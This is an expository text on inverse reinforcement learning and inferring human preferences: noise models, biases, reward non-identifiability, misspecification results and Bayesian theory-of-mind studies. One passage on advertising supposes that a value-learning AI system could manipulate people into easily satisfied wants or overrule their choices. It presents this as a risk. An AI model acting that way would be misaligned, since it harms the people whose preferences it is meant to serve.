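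Logit choice allows for errors but makes them rarer the more utility they lose. Armstrong and Mindermann note that it explains human behaviour better on various data sets. Ke (2018), in *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, shows that when logit noise is read as error, the agent is equally prone to error throughout. He also gives conditions under which choices reveal the agent's true preferences. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right that observation alone can't reveal those preferences, some such conditions are needed.

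Logit choice leads to the wrong utilities when people repeat the same error. A driver who takes the same wrong turning on 20 evenings out of 20 would appear to like that road very much. Uneven attention has a similar effect. Someone teaching a robot to carry a cup may keep the path short but forget to keep the cup away from a laptop, and the robot would infer that they don't care about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) therefore gives each feature of a task its own rationality level. The system asks people for more demonstrations that pay attention to the neglected features, and assumes that they respond to those features more reliably once asked.

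Rules built around a known bias can fit patterns that noise can't. Suppose someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. If a dollar's utility is constant and each day of delay multiplies it by the same factor δ, the first choice requires 110δ < 100 and the second requires 110δ > 100. Under hyperbolic discounting, a delay of d days instead divides the value by 1 + d:

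| | Smaller, sooner sum | Larger, later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 100 | 110/2 = 55 |
| In 30 or 31 days | 100/31 ≈ 3.23 | 110/32 ≈ 3.44 |

The rule fits both choices and predicts that after 30 days this person will want to switch to the $100. Someone who foresees such a switch may try to prevent it. For example, they may avoid a street with a cake shop, and an observer who doesn't allow for this may think they dislike the street. The fit doesn't show whether the impatience is an error or part of what the person wants. An adviser will hold out for the $110 if they consider it an error, but hand over the $100 if they consider it a preference.

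Direct evidence of a bias usually comes from cases where people's choices change even though what they want should be the same. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe a study in which long-time heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were craving one, although both groups faced the same future situation. The obvious explanation is that people without a craving underestimate how strong it will be. Other cases remain ambiguous. Someone who would be happier without sweets in the house, but never gets rid of them, may be naive about temptation or may hate admitting to weakness, and in simple settings both would lead to the same choices.

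An observer needs a different correction for an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. Suppose a chess player takes a pawn and loses the queen on the next move. With the usual values of 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen, a player who looks one move ahead sees a gain of 1, while one who looks two moves ahead sees a net loss of 8. An observer who assumes the player looked two moves ahead will conclude that the player cares more about pawns than queens. Short-sighted rules fitted the tennis servers best in seven of the ten pairings, which is some evidence for short horizons. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses the idea to teach robots from a few demonstrations, by inferring which goal a planner with limited abilities would have been pursuing.

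The assumed rule also affects conclusions about whole populations. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) describes choices between two goods that can be explained in two ways. In one explanation, everyone is rational, but half the people would give up a lot of one good for the other and half would give up little. In the other, everyone has the same moderate taste, but only half choose rationally. A planner would treat these two populations very differently.

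Köszegi and Rabin used bets on coin flips to identify a mistake people make, then used that mistake to interpret a choice between berries. Applying a rule from one kind of choice to another assumes that people go wrong in the same way in both. Algorithms that learn people's biases rely on similar assumptions, and even a small error in the rule can seriously distort the inferred utility function. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether people can be led to choose more as the assumed rule requires.

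### What people assume about one another

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Most people who saw the woman lying awake after her late coffee would say that she wants to sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem also applies to human observers, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. The two researchers call these normative assumptions, because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. One plausible source is people's habit of imagining themselves in another person's position, which leads them to attribute to that person wants and weaknesses like their own.

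If this is right, an AI system can't learn what people want just by watching them, however much it watches. It could predict everything they do and still treat them as perfectly rational. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong concludes that such a system needs at least some human-labelled examples. He adds that programmers who correct a "bug" in what the system has learned are often putting in their own preferences.

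What people say is one source of labels. A system that assumes expressions of regret are accurate can learn from "I wish I hadn't had that coffee" that the coffee was a mistake. *Normative assumptions* considers trusting what people say more generally, but points out that they sometimes lie, mislead or misjudge themselves. The system would then need a further assumption about which statements to believe. Human writing contains many such statements, but a system trained on it can only treat them as more behaviour unless someone chooses to count them as evidence of what people want.

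People disagree about how many assumptions are needed. A commenter on Armstrong's blog post described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argued that this one example, combined with the obvious assumption that he didn't want to be stabbed, rules out a large share of the absurd reward functions, and that a reasonable number of examples might rule out enough. Armstrong agreed that the reversed and indifferent pairs are easy to exclude, but thought that many other wrong pairs would remain and that excluding them all would amount to writing out the right one by hand. Neither of them had tested this.

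Another commenter suggested looking for a simple reward function that the person is effective at pursuing. This would exclude a person who always fails, but the commenter noticed that it tends to identify means instead of ends. Someone who spends forty years earning money would seem to want money itself, whatever they planned to do with it.

The same assumptions determine which influences on a choice count as legitimate. Suppose a website shows manipulative advertisements and people buy the product. The buyers may be rational and want the product once they have seen the advertisement, or the advertisement may have overridden what they want. Both explanations predict the same sales. A system that accepts the first has a reason to manipulate people into wants that are easy to satisfy. A system that assumes people are irrational may also have a reason to overrule them, since it could often get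 them more of what it thinks they want by deciding for them.

Agreement about what other people want also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If one group's judgements supply the labels, the system will infer utility functions that the other group would dispute, and neither group could use the observed behaviour to settle the dispute.

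## Work out what the data fix and what an error costs

Suppose the observer knows which actions the agent noticed, what it believed and which choice rule it follows, and has watched it long enough to know its whole policy. If the agent makes separate choices, like the person at the hundred lunches, the observer can work out the differences between its utilities. This doesn't work when each action changes what the agent can do next, because the agent may take an action for its immediate utility or for what it leads to, and the observer can't distinguish these motives using the policy alone.

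### A reward of zero fits any policy

In 2000, Ng and Russell showed exactly which reward functions fit a policy if the agent always takes the best action. From each state, the observer works out the total reward the agent would collect by following its policy, and compares it with the total from doing something else once and then returning to the policy. The reward function fits if no such departure raises the total. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

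$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here R lists the reward for arriving in each state, and P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is below 1. The inverse matrix adds up discounted rewards over the whole future.

If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero, so the condition holds whatever the agent did. Amin and Singh point out that more observation can't eliminate this answer, because an agent with nothing to gain could behave in any way in any environment (the states, the available actions and the probabilities of where they lead). The observer therefore has to exclude the zero reward by assumption. Assuming logit choice mostly removes the problem, because a logit chooser that got the same reward from everything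 would take all actions equally often if every state had the same number of actions.

### One free number for each state

Logit choice leaves a different gap. Write Q(s, a) for the long-run value of action a in state s, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes after. With the noise scale set to 1, the logit formula gives, for any two actions a and b,

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

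Rawat and Rust conclude that a policy fixes only the differences between the long-run values of actions in the same state. It leaves open how good one state is compared with another, so the observer can't work out from the policy alone how much of an action's value comes from later rewards.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the unknowns that an observed policy leaves free. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns free. With ten states and three actions, for example, the observer must infer 30 rewards from 20 numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed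 policy.

The alternatives all have the same form. Take any function h that gives a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[h(s') \mid s,a\bigr] - h(s)$$

where s′ is the next state. Computer scientists call this potential shaping. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

$$\bigl[\gamma h(s_1) - h(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma h(s_2) - h(s_1)\bigr] + \gamma^2\bigl[\gamma h(s_3) - h(s_2)\bigr] + \dots = -h(s_0)$$

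because everything after −h(s₀) cancels. The total changes by an amount that depends only on where the agent starts, not on what it does. The differences between its actions' long-run values therefore stay the same, and so does its policy.

### The locked door

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 starts in room A. Staying in A gives a reward of 0.5 at each step, going through the door to room B gives 0, and being in B gives 1 at every step forever. Staying in A forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Being in B is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, but it starts one step later, so going is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the agent always takes the best action, it will go to B.

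Now set h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10.

| Action | Original reward | Change | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.5 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Remain in B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |

With the shifted rewards, staying is still worth 5 and going is still worth 9, so the agent still goes. But the original rewards describe an agent that wants to be in B, while the shifted ones describe an agent that values going through the door and gets nothing from being in B.

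Then someone locks the door, so an agent that tries it remains in A. Under the original rewards, the agent should stay put and collect 0.5 at each step. But the shifted rewards give 9 for every attempt, so a robot that had learned them from watching the agent would try the door forever.

An even simpler reward function always fits a logit chooser. Rawat and Rust note that the observer can set each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. A student who studies on 90 percent of evenings then gets a reward of ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for studying and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for not studying, as if they liked studying for its own sake. With these rewards, every state has the same long-run value of zero, so it makes no difference where an action leads. The observer would predict that the student keeps studying on 90 percent of evenings even after the university cancels the exam. Cao and colleagues point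 out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly treat the agent as short-sighted in this way.

This ambiguity doesn't matter while the environment stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that every reward function that fits a logit chooser's policy gives the same difference in value between any two policies. In the two rooms, going is worth 4 more than staying under either set of rewards. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also find the ambiguity harmless in an unchanged environment, both for perfect optimisers and for the usual kinds of logit chooser, but they find no such guarantee in a new one. People often infer rewards because they expect the environment to change, for example through a tax rate that nobody has tried.

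### Fix some rewards in advance

The observer can supply the n missing numbers by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. In a sequence of choices, setting that reward to 0 in every state is a claim about the agent, and Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Setting the banana's utility to 0 in the hundred lunches was only a convention, because nothing followed from that choice except the fruit.

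Suppose the observer knows that staying in A gives a reward of 0.5, and assumes that B gives 0 because the agent does nothing there. They will infer exactly the shifted rewards, because only a reward of 9 for going through the door can then reproduce the policy. With these rewards, the observer fits the policy perfectly but makes the wrong prediction for the locked door.

Some situations offer a safer assumption. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to pay for the next. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the series, so it is reasonable to set both the reward for quitting and the value of everything after it to zero. This assumption let the researchers separate the pleasure of an episode from the wish to find out what happens next. They predicted that a publisher would earn more by charging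 for the most gripping episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that the known quantity can also be the average reward over the actions in each state, instead of one action's reward. In medicine, for example, this average could come from records of how patients fared under their doctors' usual decisions.

The observer can also assume that rewards depend only on the state and not on the action. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Fu and colleagues (2018) that, if the result of each action is also certain, the observer can recover the reward function up to a constant. Fu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot by disabling two of its legs. With a reward function learned by their method, the robot developed a new way of crawling, whereas a rival method failed completely. In the two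 rooms, assuming that rewards depend only on the state excludes the shifted rewards, which give 9 for an action, but it also excludes the original ones, because staying in A and leaving it give different rewards.

### Watch the agent somewhere else

A second environment can replace these assumptions with data. Suppose the agent in the two rooms is a logit chooser with a noise scale of 1, and the observer also watches it with the door locked. Both of its actions lead back to A, so their long-run values differ only by the gap between their immediate rewards. With the original rewards, staying earns 0.5 more than trying the door, and the agent stays about 62 percent of the time. With the shifted rewards, it would stay about once in 5,000 steps.

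The same observation deals with every other choice of h. Potential shaping changes the gap between the rewards for staying and for trying the door to

$$0.5 + 0.9\,h(A) - 0.9\,h(B)$$

and this equals the observed 0.5 only if h(A) = h(B). All the rewards then change by the same amount, which makes no difference to behaviour. So the observer has identified the reward function up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works for any two environments that differ enough in where actions lead. Two different discount factors can be enough too, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also examines this case. But an observer will rarely see one person with two discount factors, so they would usually have to compare two people and assume that both want the same things.

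Observing a second environment that differs only slightly from the first is of little use in practice. Suppose the door sticks one time in a hundred instead of being locked. To rule out the shifted rewards, the observer must now detect an error of 0.9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.09 in the reward for going, instead of 9. Cao and colleagues warn that when two environments give nearly the same equations, small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the rewards.

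Amin and Singh show that an observer who can design the environments, deciding where every action leads, can recover a perfect optimiser's reward function except for its zero point and unit. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. Such growth is typical of procedures in which each answer halves the remaining range, since ten halvings narrow a range about a thousandfold. Most observers have to choose from a fixed list of environments. Amin and Singh show that they can do nearly as well as possible by picking the most informative environment at each stage.

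*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind for settings where demonstrations are harder to obtain than changes to the environment. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The observer first tries every environment to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly chooses the one where the remaining uncertainty about the rewards matters most. In experiments, the method needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that competing methods used to get equally good results in other environments. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer has already listed. The observer must also know the noise scale, or accept an additional error that grows with how far the agent falls short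 of the assumed rule.

### Joining a gym and going home

So far, each step of delay has multiplied a reward by the same factor, which is called exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider agents that discount in other ways. In their example, the agent uses the same hyperbolic discounting as the person who chose between $100 and $110. Buying a gym membership pays −1, exercising pays −16, enjoying the benefits pays 30, and going home pays 0. Before it joins, the agent values the whole plan at

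$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$$

and would like to join and exercise. Once it has joined, exercising is worth only −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of agents with any other kind of discounting generally doesn't fix the reward function well enough to identify the best policy. A variation on the gym example shows how this can happen even if the environment never changes. Suppose the agent foresees that it would go home after joining. Joining would then bring a reward of −1 and no benefits, so it doesn't join. Now suppose the reward is −7 for exercising and 12 for the benefits. At the gym, exercising is worth −7 + 12/2 = −1, as before, so the agent again foresees going home and doesn't join. All its comparisons are the same under both reward functions,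 so even noise in its choices wouldn't help the observer.

But before the agent joins, the plan of joining and exercising is now worth −1 − 7/2 + 12/3 = −0.5 instead of 1. A friend who could hold the agent to the plan, and who goes by the agent's view before joining, should do so if the benefits are worth 30 but not if they are worth 12.

### Which errors are harmless?

No observer knows the choice rule, the discount factor and the environment exactly. A wrong assumption does no harm if the inferred reward function still ranks policies as the true one does. A wrong noise scale, for example, changes only the unit, as it did with the lunches. Skalse and Abate find that inference under the usual choice rules is robust to some errors but highly sensitive to others. A slight error in the discount factor, or in where actions are assumed to lead, can produce a very large error in the reward function.

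Much of the trouble with discount factors comes from delay. Suppose an apprentice is indifferent between a payment of 1 today and a certificate in 50 months.

| Monthly discount factor | Value of the certificate on the day it arrives | Most the apprentice would give up today to get it in 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (real) | 1/0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 (assumed) | 1/0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 13.0 | 7.8 |

Both rows fit the apprentice's choice perfectly, but a college that relied on the assumed discount factor would charge far too much for a faster course.

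Even two versions of logit choice can lead an observer to infer different rewards from the same behavior. In the first, the agent values each action as if it will choose perfectly from then on. In the second, it also counts the benefit of being able to choose whatever suits it at each later step. With the original rewards, an open door and a noise scale of 1, the first agent goes from A to B 60 percent of the time and the second only 39 percent, because A offers a choice at every step and B doesn't. Suppose an observer sees the 39 percent and knows the rewards for going and for B. If they assume the first version, they will infer that the reward for staying is 0.94, when it is actually 0.5.

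In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan tested reward inference on simulated agents with various kinds of irrationality. When the observer knew which kind an agent had, the irrationality sometimes made its rewards harder to infer and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming ordinary logit choice made inference far worse than any of the irrationalities did. These included short-sightedness, which misleads the observer just as the chess player who took the pawn did.

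### When a small error stays small

These results don't establish how close to the truth a choice rule has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, report one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging one is that even a very close rule may not be good enough. For any task with continuous actions and any record of behaviour, there is an agent whose choice probabilities are as close as we like to the assumed rule's, in every state and for every reward function. Yet the observer's estimate of that agent's reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

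An agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 illustrates their construction. It prefers high numbers if its reward parameter θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. The observer sees it pick 0.9 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that agents with θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times likelier to pick any number in an interval a trillionth wide around 0.9. The quirk affects only about one pick in a thousand, so the assumed rule describes these agents almost perfectly. Yet they are by far the likeliest to pick the exact number that the observer saw. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the recorded action.

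The encouraging answer needs a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. This rules out an action that becomes less popular as a reward rises and then more popular again. With θ for the real parameters, θ̃ for the inferred ones, π for the real policy and π̃ for the one that the assumed rule predicts from the real rewards, the condition guarantees that

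$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta \rVert^2 \ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\bigr)$$

The left-hand side is the expected squared error in the reward parameters. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The formula averages it over the states the agent visits. If c is 0.1 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.2, so the error is typically below about 0.45. Improving the choice rule reduces the divergence and lowers this limit in proportion.

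The limit may still be too loose to help. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma)}\;\lvert \tilde\gamma - \gamma \rvert$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ is the assumed discount factor. With two actions, a largest reward of 1 and the apprentice's discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, this comes to 320, which rules out almost nothing. So their result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that small errors in the discount factor can be very costly.

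Hong and colleagues also tested natural errors. In simulated grids, agents underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards. In a game where players land a spacecraft on a pad, ten people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed rule came closer to the real behaviour, with no sign of sudden failures. But each test estimated only one number, such as the pad's position, which leaves much less room for error than estimating a full reward function.

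Skalse and Abate object that the distance between two sets of rewards is a poor measure of error. In the two rooms, the original and shifted rewards are far apart but lead to the same behaviour. Yet raising the reward for staying only from 0.89 to 0.91 makes staying better than going. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which seldom exists, and don't establish when log-concavity should hold. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails. They warn that anyone who relies on the limit when log-concavity fails could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

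### Test the estimate in a new environment

Researchers often check an estimate by predicting behaviour they left out of the calculation. Rawat and Rust mention a 2008 study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh that correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the held-back routes. That is good evidence that the estimate predicts ordinary driving. But if the held-back behaviour comes from the same environment, every reward function that potential shaping produces will predict it equally well. Predicting drivers' detours after a bridge closes would be a better test of the rewards.

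If the observer can't run such a test, they can make the prediction with every reward function that fits, and see whether the answers agree. According to Rawat and Rust, Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showed that some predictions about new situations hold across the whole set, while others depend on which reward function the observer picks. The two rooms contain examples of both:

| Change | Prediction from the original rewards | Prediction from the shifted rewards |
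|---|---|---|
| None | Go to B | Go to B |
| An extra 0.5 for staying in A | Stay | Stay |
| Door locked | Stay | Try the door for ever |

The bonus raises the value of staying forever from 5 to 10 with either set of rewards. Every other choice of h gives the same prediction, because the bonus doesn't change where actions lead. The observer can therefore predict the bonus's effect without knowing which rewards are right, but must know how much the bonus is worth to the agent. The observer should not predict what the agent will do about the locked door.

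In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) learn from several imperfect agents. The observer states how much reward each agent's behaviour might be losing, and keeps every reward function that respects all these limits. Suppose the observer of the two rooms knows that the reward is 0 for going and 1 for being in B, but doesn't know the reward for staying. One agent goes and loses nothing, so the reward for staying is at most 0.9. Another stays for ever and loses at most 4 in total, so the reward for staying is at least 0.5. More agents can only narrow this range. But if the observer had wrongly stated that the second agent loses at most 2, the range would be 0.7 to 0.9, which excludes the true reward of 0.5, and the observer would see nothing wrong in the data.

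A good fit in one environment can't reveal such mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that any policy that gives every action some probability is consistent with logit choice under some reward function. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the agent follows the logit rule, or that the observer has the agent's discount factor or beliefs right. If the observer restricts the rewards to a few features, the model can fail to fit, but the cause may be the features rather than the choice rule.

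More environments help here too. With ten states and three actions, a second environment gives the observer 40 numbers instead of 20, more than enough to determine 30 rewards. If the agent breaks the assumed rule, there may be no reward function that fits both environments, in which case the observer learns that some assumption is wrong but not which one. The observer can also repeat the estimate with several plausible discount factors and choice rules, and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

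A new environment tests the rewards only if the agent knows what has changed. An agent that keeps trying a newly locked door may enjoy trying it, as the shifted rewards imply, or it may believe that the door will open.

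## Estimate beliefs and biases together with utility

An observer who watches an agent keep trying a locked door doesn't have to decide at once whether it enjoys trying or believes that the door will open. The observer can keep both explanations, give each a probability, and adjust the probabilities as the agent does more. This is joint inference, and it has three steps:

1. Write a model that gives the probability of each action for any combination of utilities, beliefs and biases.
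2. Give each combination a prior, meaning the probability the observer assigns to it before seeing any behaviour.
3. Multiply each prior by the probability of the observed behaviour under that combination, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

The third step is Bayes' rule. With u for the agent's utilities, b for its beliefs and c for its choice rule, including any biases and noise,

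$$P(u, b, c \mid \text{actions}) \ \propto\ P(\text{actions} \mid u, b, c)\; P(u, b, c)$$

If the agent takes several actions, the observer multiplies by the probability of each in turn. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) infers an agent's goal this way, beginning with a list of every possible goal and starting position. Its general formula also covers the agent's beliefs, but the calculation assumes that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly, so the observer doesn't have to infer those beliefs.

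### A closed noodle shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a walk that is easy to misread under that assumption. In a simplified version, a woman can reach a vegetarian café by a short street or by a long one that passes a noodle shop, which is closed today. She takes the long street, reaches the noodle shop and walks on to the café.

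Suppose her favourite meal gives her a utility of 6 and the other meal 2, and taking the long street lowers her utility by 2 wherever she eats. The observer thinks she is equally likely to prefer noodles or the café's food, and equally likely to believe that the noodle shop is open or to know that it is closed. She follows the logit rule with a noise scale of 1, and values each street by the best meal she expects to find on it.

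If she prefers noodles and thinks the shop is open, the long street is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to her and the short street 2, so she takes the long one with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e²) ≈ 0.88. In the other three cases she expects no better meal on the long street, so it is worth 2 less to her than the short one, and she takes it with probability 0.12.

| Prefers | Thinks the noodle shop is | Prior | Chance of taking the long street | Probability after the walk |
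|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | Open | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Noodles | Closed | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Café | Open | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Café | Closed | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The first two rows add up to 0.81, so she probably prefers noodles even though she ate at the café. An observer who assumes she knew the shop was closed leaves that probability at 0.5 and has to attribute the detour to noise. An observer who doesn't realise the shop was closed will think she walked past noodles she could have had, and will give a probability of only 0.12 that she prefers them.

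The answer also depends on the prior. If the observer had given only a 10 percent chance that she thought the shop was open, the probability that she prefers noodles would be 0.62 instead of 0.81. Bayes' rule only compares the explanations on the list. If she takes the long street again tomorrow, when she knows about the closure, she may like walking there, but the observer can't reach that conclusion without adding that explanation as a fifth row.

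### Doughnuts on the way

The woman could also be taking the long walk to avoid being tempted by a doughnut shop on the short street. Evans and colleagues therefore added hyperbolic discounting to their model. Some of their simulated walkers are sophisticated and foresee that they will give in to temptation, while others are naive and don't.

A naive walker's mistake can reveal a lot about her utilities. Suppose a doughnut chain has one branch three minutes from Alice's office and another four minutes away in a different direction, on the way to the vegetarian café five minutes away. Alice sets out for the café but stops at the second branch. Without discounting of this kind, neither preference explains her walk, because she would have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted a doughnut and continued to the café if she wanted its food.

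We can divide each utility by 1 plus the delay in minutes, as we did with the $100 and $110. Let C be the utility of eating at the café and D that of eating a doughnut. Alice sets out for the café if C/6 > D/4, or C > 1.5D. At the door of the second branch, the café is still a minute away, so she gives in if D > C/2, or C < 2D. So if Alice is naive, the café is worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much to her as a doughnut. If she were a perfect planner, walking to the café would show only that she preferred it to a doughnut.

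*Human irrationality* gives an example in which a rational person's behavior doesn't reveal which of two rewards is larger. Both rewards lie near a hole, and the risk of falling in is high enough that a rational person stays away in either case. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns which one it is.

The narrow range makes the temptation explanation less probable under Bayes' rule. If the observer thought beforehand that C could be anything from 0 to 4 times D, only an eighth of that range would make a naive Alice take this walk. An explanation based on false beliefs doesn't require such a coincidence, since Alice may just not have known that the nearer branch was open.

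Evans and colleagues compared their program's inferences with people's in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them two earlier trips that suggested a taste for the café. These people rated temptation as the best explanation of walks like Alice's and the woman's.
- They gave another 71 people neither piece of information and asked for explanations in their own words. False beliefs and ordinary preferences now came up more often than temptation, and they also scored higher in the program.
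- They showed 50 people a walker who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54 percent of the people thought so too.

The third experiment shows that many people don't just count choices, because counting alone would favour doughnuts. It doesn't show that most people would favour the café, since the interval around that 54 percent runs from 47 to 61. The program's 0.59 depended on the priors as well as the three trips, and it rose when the researchers gave high noise a lower prior probability.

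### Trucks and sweets

A year later, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied how people infer beliefs and desires from movement. In their main example, a student can see a Korean food truck from his office. He walks past it, looks round the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that his favourite is the Mexican truck, which isn't there, and that he had thought it was round the corner.

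Their model splits the inference into parts. For a single action A,

$$\Pr(B, D, P, S \mid A) \ \propto\ \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\,\Pr(P \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

S is the situation, P is what the student sees, B stands for his beliefs B₀ before looking and B₁ after, and D is his utilities. From right to left, the factors are the prior, what he can see from where he stands, how that changes his beliefs, and how he acts on them. We can infer his beliefs and utilities mainly by assuming that walking takes effort, so he wouldn't go round the corner unless he hoped to find something better there.

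Sixteen people watched animations of 73 such walks and rated the student's desires and initial beliefs. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model, two versions that each lacked one part, and simple rules based on which way the student moved.

| Model | Correlation with judgements of desire | Correlation with judgements of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
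| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rules about movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the inferred desires fit worse. In a second experiment, participants knew the student's ranking of three food carts and had to work out the carts' locations from his path. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, and no other model's exceeded 0.63.

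*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) used simpler choices, in which the chooser knows every option. Suppose each kind of sweet has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, so the expected utility of sweet X is 1.40. If someone chooses X over A, updating by Bayes' rule with the logit rule as the likelihood raises X's expected utility to 1.51. Choosing X over both A and B raises it to 1.56. Choosing a bag with X and A over a bag with just B raises it only to 1.45, because the chooser may have wanted A, or simply more sweets.

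The researchers asked 85 students to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X, or a tolerance for X where the options were electric shocks. The model's ranking had a correlation with the students' average ranking of 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. A shortcut that ranks choices only by how probable they would be if X were the favourite had a negative correlation. Someone offered only X is certain to take it, so the shortcut gives that choice the highest possible score even though it is no evidence of a preference for X.

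### Give people a known goal

The tennis study inferred servers' beliefs by assuming that they wanted to win. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) took the same approach in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* to infer how people think a machine will respond to their controls. They assumed that people choose nearly as well as possible given those beliefs.

Observing one task isn't enough to tell what a player believes about the controls. Suppose a player has to reach a target below them and presses "left". They may believe that "left" moves them down, or that every button leads to the target. Either belief would explain the press. If the next target is to the right, a player with the first belief will avoid "left", while one with the second might press any button. The researchers therefore used several tasks. In some tests, they also assumed that a player always expects a result that some button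 could really produce.

The first experiment simulated a user who had mixed up the buttons for moving around a grid. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the user knows what the buttons do, inferred the wrong rewards. Learning the user's beliefs first, from tasks with known rewards, made it possible to infer the rewards in new tasks accurately. A rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards together, with no known rewards, did better than chance but much worse than this two-step method.

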